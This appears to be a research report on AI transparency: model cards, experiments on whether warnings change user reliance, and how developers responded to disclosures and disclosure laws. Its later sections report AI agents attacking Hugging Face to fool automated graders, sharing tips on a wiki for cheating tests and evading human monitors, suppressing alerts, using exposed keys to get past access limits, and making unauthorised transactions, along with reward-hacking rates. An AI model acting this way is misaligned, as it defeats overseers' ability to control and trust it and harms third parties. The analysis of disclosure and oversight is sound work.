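A model card might report that a model answered 70% of a set of questions about handling dangerous viruses, and conclude that it would not give much help to someone making a weapon. That conclusion has some support if specialists score 95% on the same questions, but a specialist score of 50% would count against it. Readers also need to know what score would have worried the developer, because a company that sets no limit beforehand can judge any result acceptable.

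Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index had published thresholds of some kind. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Numbers would make it harder for a company to change its standard after seeing a test result, though they would not fix a test that is too easy.

Outsiders could check a developer's conclusions if they could repeat its tests. Wan and colleagues found that only two of the 12 companies that published ability tests provided the code and prompts needed to rerun them. Only IBM did so for its risk tests, and no company did for its safeguard tests.

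None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the answers to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution, but one that has already seen the harmful requests in a safety test will look safer than it is. For example, suppose 60 of the 100 requests in a safety test resemble a model's training examples and the other 40 are new to it. If the model refuses all of the 60 but only half of the 40, it would score 80%.

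Tests are generally better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that its risk is low. When GPT-6 Astra exploited previously unreported flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, that was enough to establish the capability. To conclude that the remaining risk was low enough for release, OpenAI also had to rely on its filters, its monitoring and its limits on who could use the most dangerous functions. Only three of the companies in the 2025 Index (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well their safeguards worked, so for most models readers cannot judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

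Outside testers are sometimes unconvinced too, as METR was by part of Anthropic's February risk report and Apollo was by its own results for Astra. A detailed report can contain accurate numbers that don't fully support its conclusion.

### What a long system card reveals

OpenAI's card for Astra shows that developers sometimes publish unflattering results. It includes Apollo's doubts and the first three findings in the table below, which a company that wanted only to advertise would have left out. Publishing them makes the rest of the card more believable, although readers still can't confirm most of it.

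| What the card reports | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of tests in simulated offices, and in 4.3% with a policy on when to stop and ask | The same scenarios and scoring rules, plus ordinary access to the model |
| A monitor caught fewer than 11% of deliberate errors when Astra had instructions to avoid detection | OpenAI's monitor and the model's full written reasoning |
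| Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs | Apollo's task and the near-final version it tested |
| Safeguards made the remaining risk low enough for release | Records of what the safeguards caught and missed, and of how OpenAI reached its decision |

The first result is the easiest to check. A research group could build its own simulated office and see whether Astra behaves similarly, though different scenarios would give a different percentage. The last result matters most to the public and is the hardest to verify from outside.

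An outsider cannot tell whether a model card that lists several moderate faults omits a worse one, even if the company publishes more pages of results. An auditor with access to the company's list of planned and completed tests could find out fairly quickly.

### Length and usefulness

Companies' written answers to the Transparency Index have become longer since 2023. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to their own detailed instructions and partly to companies now explaining why they will not disclose something instead of leaving the answer blank. These explanations are useful, but they lengthen the answers without giving more facts about the model.

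Short answers can be unhelpful too. IBM earned its point for publishing a risk evaluation with a list of seven scores, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. A bank considering the model cannot tell from the 0.81 how often it would reveal a customer's details, although the bank's engineers could investigate further using the materials IBM published for repeating the test.

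Published information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, the researchers searched public documents for weeks and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. The agent also returned a lot of irrelevant material, which experts had to remove. Customers choosing a model are likely to miss more than these specialists did, because they have less time to search.

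The two figures on unauthorised transactions are among the most useful in the Astra card. They show a fault that could cost a customer money, and that a clear policy on when to stop and ask reduced it by more than a third in difficult tests. A customer can act on that without reading the rest of the card, but could miss it because the figures take up only a line.

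## Experiments on whether readers act on stated limitations

Researchers can test whether people act on a published limitation by showing it to some people but not others and comparing what they do. Most such experiments test only two of the six steps described in the first section, namely whether people understand a limitation and whether they act on it. They do not test whether anyone would have looked for the limitation or whether the developer would have fixed the fault.

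### People who choose or build on models

The best-known test of model cards took place on Hugging Face in 2022. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) first examined 32,111 cards for *What's documented in AI?* Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

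The team added the cards in two batches a week apart. It compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards it did not alter. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

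Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have held back the first batch. But the holiday fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after both batches, so it does not explain the difference well. The team measured each model against its own earlier average, so in a batch of 16, a few models that happened to become popular could account for much of the rise.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely. A detailed card usually explains what a model is for and how to start using it, which may be what attracts people. A successful warning could also reduce downloads. Suppose 100 people download a model each week, and 20 of them want it for a medical task it does badly. If the card persuades those 20 to look elsewhere, downloads fall by 20% because the warning worked.

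More recent data provide little evidence that good documentation makes models popular. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted safety-related terms in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found almost no relationship between the number of terms and downloads (*R*² below 0.01). They conclude that demand does not drive documentation. However, all 500 models were already popular, so the comparison can't show whether poor documentation stops a model from becoming popular. Counting terms also gives equal weight to a vague disclaimer and a measured failure rate.

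The form of a card may matter too. Crisan and colleagues found in 2022 that interactive model cards helped people understand how a model behaves, according to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests simpler summaries of expected performance, because an everyday user may not know what a score of 85% on MMLU, a common benchmark, means.

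A score can also mislead expert buyers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, describes a trial with 1,298 members of the public. AI models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A hospital that saw only the first figure would badly overestimate how often its patients could identify their conditions with the model.

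None of these studies recorded a company rejecting or restricting a model because of something in its documentation. A researcher could test whether companies do this by asking purchasing teams to choose among the same products and showing only half the teams the known limitations.

### Trusting less and trusting rightly

A warning can make people more cautious and still leave them worse off. Suppose an AI model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 90% of each. If the user gets half of the remaining questions right alone, the total is 77 correct answers. After reading a warning, the user accepts only 60% of each. The user now accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 18, but also rejects 24 more right ones, and the total falls to 68. This general caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer from the model does much more harm than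 the user's own mistakes. A better warning would lead the user to reject mainly the wrong answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. Some people saw the advice unchanged, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with high-uncertainty words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

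The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions, when their own first answer had been different.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow right advice less. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance (*p* = 0.04), and it did not do so for the bean estimates. No version of the advice significantly improved people's final performance on either task.

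This is mildly encouraging for a notice that takes almost no effort to add. But only one of the 12 comparisons of this ratio, across tasks and ways of measuring reliance, was significant, which could easily happen by chance. On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence when they had relied on the advice wrongly than when they had done so rightly, so a user's confidence is a poor sign that a warning has worked.

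### General warnings to ordinary users

Sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, is hard for users to notice because it means telling them what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

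The simple AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The researchers decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, with confidence intervals that reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a small useful effect is still possible but a large one is not. Everyone in the study talked to a flattering chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the same warnings would make people reject good advice.

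A review by Blanchard and colleagues found a similar pattern in other studies. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, telling people about AI's weaknesses as a source reduced their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Across the studies in the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

Statements about how accurate a system is may have more effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that in several earlier experiments with simpler systems, people relied more on a system when researchers described it as more accurate. They found no study of persuasion by chatbots that had varied the stated accuracy. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because a fluent conversation gives people many other reasons to believe what they read.

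People also find it hard to leave a question unanswered when an answer is available. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped saying they didn't know once they could get AI advice, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% without AI. Paying for accuracy improved their answers and made them ask for advice less, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. The experiments did not test warnings, but if payment only partly overcomes this tendency, a warning in small print is unlikely to do much better.

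### Showing when a model is unsure

An AI system can attach an estimate of its own uncertainty to each answer, which tells the user more than a general warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing these estimates. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before answering. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

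People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they did make people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each reasoning step also led people to check fewer outside sources. No display reliably improved accuracy.

One possible reason is that the scores were not very reliable. The researchers deliberately used the kind of estimates current systems produce, which often indicate high confidence even when the answer is wrong. Someone who trusts such a score instead of searching the web may be worse off. The three displays also differed in both their graphics and their methods of calculating uncertainty, so the study can't isolate the effect of showing more detail.

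Stated uncertainty seems to help readers more when it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) reworded a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may only make an answer sound complete, without making it easier to check as a link does.

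### Doctors and other professionals

Professionals don't necessarily know where an AI system goes wrong, even in their own subject. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 fourth-year medical students to diagnose three written cases, then showed them an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

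The title overstates this result. The students mostly ignored the advice with or without the warning, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The confidence interval also includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds that a student would switch. The researchers designed every case to fit both diagnoses, so they could not tell whether a switch was a mistake.

Doctors trained in how AI works can also be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. All of them could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for half the physicians, and this half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the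 errors.

Novices may gain even less. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. If wrong advice does harm and right advice helps little, it is more important for users to know when to ignore the system than how well it performs on average.

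The most promising evidence for this kind of disclosure comes from a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss. Participants who read descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three fields. A comparable statement about Astra would be that, in simulated offices, it made more unauthorised transactions when it had no policy on when to stop and ask. A user can act on that more easily than on a warning that AI makes mistakes.

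Cabrera's study is only indirect evidence about doctors and programmers, because it did not test them at work. It still suggests that developers should publish error patterns, because experts may not discover them on their own. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even specialists can struggle to tell which tasks an AI system will do badly.

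There is less evidence about programmers. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting uncertain parts of AI-written code made the code easier to interpret. They note that marking the parts a programmer is likely to edit may be clearer than marking the words the model considered improbable. An improbable word can be correct and need no editing.

### Where to put a warning

A limitation stated in a separate document reaches only the people who open it. If 5% of a model's users read its system card and a fifth of those change what they do, the card directly changes what 1% of users do. A standing notice reaches nearly everyone, but it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A warning on the answers most at risk of being wrong could be more useful, if those answers can be identified.

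Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people read short passages about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in one of several positions or no disclaimer. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.26 out of 5 when it was a banner at the top, 3.40 when it was in bold at the end and 3.23 when it was in ordinary text at the end. These differences were not significant. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question probably did not measure influence very well.

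*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on individual answers during ordinary use. A browser extension used a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded the results without showing them to the 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users. In the second, it displayed a coloured label under each reply, which participants could click for details.

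Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in their behaviour. Participants were paid to give feedback on the warnings, so ordinary users would probably notice them less. The study had no comparison group that went without warnings in the second week, and it was too small to rule out modest effects.

Another problem is that the extension flagged 43.9% of replies in the second week, mostly for minor concerns. When the researchers tested its instructions on 100 conversations they had labelled themselves, it correctly judged whether there was any problem in 75 of them. A second person judged 71 correctly, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding what deserves a warning. Warnings that are this frequent and often debatable are not much more specific than a permanent notice.

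These experiments don't establish the best place to state a limitation. Their warnings covered different subjects, they measured different outcomes, and none compared a system card, a standing notice and a targeted warning about the same fault.

### Repeated use

People may learn to ignore a warning they see every day. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility about their own reminder, since half their participants finished in under ten minutes. The conversations in the sycophancy experiment were also too short to test it, and Elangovan and colleagues showed their warnings for only a week.

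*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out how to measure such changes for an AI tool that gives advice. It divides the tool's effect at time *t* into two parts:

*τ* = *δ* + Δ

Here *τ* is the effect on people who have used the tool repeatedly, *δ* is the effect on people seeing it for the first time, and Δ is the effect of habituation. Habituation can change how often people follow the tool, how much they gain when they do, or both.

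Suppose new users follow a tool in 40% of cases and are 10 percentage points more accurate in those cases, so *δ* is 4 points. After a month, they follow it in 70% of cases but are less selective, and their accuracy in those cases improves by only 4 points. The effect *τ* is then 2.8 points and Δ is −1.2, so they benefit less from the tool even though they rely on it more. Researchers could study a warning in the same way, by comparing people who have seen it for a month with people who see it for the first time and people who never see it.

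Long use would matter less if people learned a system's faults from experience. Jones and colleagues tested whether they do in four experiments, in which participants discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Participants generally trusted the assistants from the start, and trusted them less only after seeing evidence that the assistants were wrong.

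A programmer often finds out quickly that an assistant's code is faulty, because it may fail when it runs, but someone who asks for advice about a family dispute may never find out that the advice was bad. Published failure rates could be most useful in cases like the family dispute. However, Jones and colleagues let participants discover the assistants' records for themselves, and did not test whether stating those records beforehand would have protected the participants.

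## What developers changed after publication, voluntary or required by law

Publishing a fault can protect people who never read about it, if the developer then fixes it. The best early evidence that developers fix published faults comes from facial analysis software. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of products that classify faces as male or female. They tested the products on photographs of members of parliament, which were better balanced by sex and skin tone than the usual test sets. The products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, were all least accurate on darker-skinned women.

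### The companies that Gender Shades named

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
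| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit improved, mostly on darker-skinned women. IBM's product had classified 65.3% of them correctly, and the later version classified about 83% correctly, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. Amazon's gap in 2018 was nearly as large as IBM's and Face++'s had been before the audit. This suggests that naming a company made a difference, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's gap was 49 points in 2017, it had narrowed by as much as IBM's.

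The researchers also sent the companies their results privately on December 19, 2017, seven weeks before *The New York Times* wrote about the audit. IBM released its new version 66 days later, only two weeks after the article, so it had probably done much of the work before the article appeared. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. The improvement could therefore have come from the private feedback, the knowledge that publication was coming, or the publicity.

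Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals at once pressured each to keep up with the others. In that case, competition helped fix the fault. The companies could easily compete on it because outsiders could measure it through ordinary customer access and better training data could apparently reduce it.

The fix was also narrow. In the follow-up, IBM's software still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women. IBM's own repeat of the test gave 3.5%, but it counted only the answers in which the software had at least 99% confidence. The companies did not have the original photographs, but they could have tuned their products to the set because the published audit explained how to recreate it. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times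 as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

One of IBM's remedies was a more varied dataset, but the company built it from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling facial recognition products to police, at least for a time. Those decisions followed mass protests against racism and police violence, so the audit only partly explains them.

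### OpenAI's reforms after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on August 26, 2026, lists dozens of changes. The company was cutting off its research computers from most outside networks and moving risky code into isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. It had already extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

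OpenAI also now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. In June, on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

OpenAI also created a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. In early experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its former level when the company gave the model the instructions and software from its commercial coding product instead of the sparser set-up it used for research. If that result holds up, this easy precaution would have made the attack much less likely.

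However, publishing the report cannot have caused most of these reforms, because OpenAI had announced many of them on August 18. It said it was responding to the attack and to its early findings about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had also started developing many of its new alignment methods before the attack. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes further controls on Astra, including encryption and protection for the model's weights.

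OpenAI may have worked faster because it knew it would have to explain itself in public. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. The company was also under pressure from state officials. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in the week of the report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Because OpenAI had so many reasons to act, nobody can isolate the effect of the report.

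In August OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the whole company and a system to stop them automatically if nobody answered an alert. When a model got online during training in September, an automatic shutdown failed. In early October the company reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These later disclosures are better evidence of how far the reforms had progressed than the report's list of reforms.

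### What outsiders found

METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the secret board, and about 700 that took part in the attack. According to Forlini, they also corrected a common account of the motive. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the hacking test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI did not include in its report the instructions it had given the agents.

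On September 4, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers with no special access, reported an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website about programming. The site had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents posted roughly 17,000 messages there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used it for about two months to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and avoiding human monitors. When moderators deleted pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup.

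Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people using OpenAI's web addresses visited the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the episode.

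Volunteers then searched for more websites that AI agents had reached. Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that agents got around limits on a public FBI database of crime statistics by using access keys that people had left exposed online. Agents also made almost 30 edits to a high-school chemistry wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers had counted at least 14 websites by September 10, but that most of the finds were small and nobody had traced most of the newly found sites to a particular company.

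OpenAI changed its position on disclosure the day after the Nightingale report. It acknowledged the episode, argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to publish a reporting framework. This change is easier to credit to publication than anything else OpenAI did after the attack, because the agents had already stopped and the only new development was that the public knew. The change affected what OpenAI would report, but not necessarily how well it controlled its agents.

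OpenAI told more to officials who could compel an answer. Two members of Congress had written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it refused to answer. California's attorney general served a subpoena around the start of October. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

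Publication may also have influenced other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models in the weeks after OpenAI did. Neither had to wait for OpenAI, so the timing suggests that its disclosure prompted them to search their records or made it less embarrassing to publish what they found.

### Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos's abilities

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios credits this announcement with prompting the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. OpenAI later released its GPT-5.6 models first as a limited preview, at the government's request.

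That is a larger effect than any model card is likely to have through its readers, but the evidence for it is thin. Axios mentions the link in one sentence of an article about a possible slowdown. Officials might have reacted the same way to a private briefing, since the discovery that AI could hack this well would have alarmed them anyway. The announcement does not explain Anthropic's own restraint, because the company had already decided to limit access by then.

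There is no sign that the disclosure lengthened anyone's testing, and it could have sped up the race by showing rivals what was possible. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn of a related danger, which is that competitors may feel they have to follow if a developer reveals that it has moved much more computing power to its own research. They recommend giving such details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries.

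The public also learned of Mythos's abilities six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. A system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about this internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that developers report how long their internal models work without supervision, how much of the change to their training systems is reviewed by a human, and how hard they have tried to fool their own monitors.

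### What a later test of the Gray Swan tracker would need

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to pass a task without doing it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

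Gray Swan wants the cheating rate to be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It resembles Gender Shades in naming several rivals at once, and it has a baseline for all of them. If Gemini's cheating rate is much lower in six months, that will not prove the tracker worked. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reduced cheating in their newest models before the tracker existed, possibly because of the Hugging Face attack. Models with the worst scores also tend to do better on a second test, because chance made some of their first scores worse.

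Private feedback is another possible cause. Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine Claude system cards that its research informed, covering releases from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI use its security platform, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Such feedback can lead developers to make changes without a public ranking. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe how government testers in Britain and the United States got access to unreleased safety filters and found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, which enabled Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen the filters.

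A better test would separate these causes. Suppose three groups of models all cheat in 50% of runs. Gray Swan publishes the first group's scores, gives the second group's scores only to their developers, and shares the third group's scores with nobody. Six months later, the three groups cheat in 20%, 30% and 40% of runs. The third group's 10-point drop would have happened anyway, private feedback adds another 10 points, and publication adds the last 10. Someone who looked only at the first group would credit publication with all 30.

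There are too few leading developers to divide into three groups. Gray Swan could instead publish a randomly chosen half of each developer's results now and the rest later. This would work only if a fix for one fault did not also affect the others. The second round would need new scenarios of similar difficulty, in case developers had trained their models on the old ones. It would also need a record of what Gray Swan had told each company privately. Asking customers whether the scores had changed what they bought would also help.

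The UK AI Security Institute studied cheating before the tracker existed, but its results cannot serve as the "before" measurement because it used different tests. CyberScoop reported that newer and more capable models in that study were no more likely to cheat, and that the institute's researchers blamed training methods. A developer's next model could therefore cheat more even if the developer's attitude to publicity had not changed.

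An outside auditor also needs to be independent. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI's model came first. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. There is no evidence that it favoured OpenAI, and Google's models did best on its test of prompt injection. But a second group should run the follow-up, or at least check it.

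### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the main duties.

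New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but its requirements were due to take effect only in January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

| Rules | What large developers publish | What they send to officials | Start |
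|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model before release covering its abilities, limitations and test results | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; a summary of risks from internal use every three months | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
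| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data | A report on each model, including its use inside the company; serious incidents within 15 days, or two for the worst | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Much of this information never reaches the public. California's quarterly summaries are confidential, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer must reveal about models it uses internally. Confidential reporting can still work if officials read the reports and act on them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

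SB 53 also requires developers to report only some incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a catastrophic risk that causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face did not reach either threshold.

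Another provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls. Agents tampered with records of their actions during the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI found that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic graders and found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. The DseWiki agents, which discussed hiding from human monitors, may come closer to what the provision describes. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told *Fortune* that US transparency laws would not cover these events.

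### Filings, alleged breaches and enforcement

California had not yet released its official reporting system in February 2026, so companies had to use contact details on a state website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In the EU, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki but would not say when. The date matters because a report filed before September 4 would mean that the law had led OpenAI to tell a regulator what it was keeping from the public, whereas the Nightingale Collective may have prompted a later one.

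The first alleged breach of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as High, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour such as deception and sabotage. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law, watchdog claims* (2026).

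The dispute shows why it matters that SB 53 makes companies liable for misleading statements about compliance. Before 2026, breaking a promise in a safety framework mainly embarrassed the company. Now it can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can seek one. Clear wording makes a breach easier to prove, so the law also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely.

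California's most important case against OpenAI relies on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices rather than on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, 2026, and also accused the company of creating a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that every major AI developer faces the same problem and that the suit singles it out. No court has ruled on the claims.

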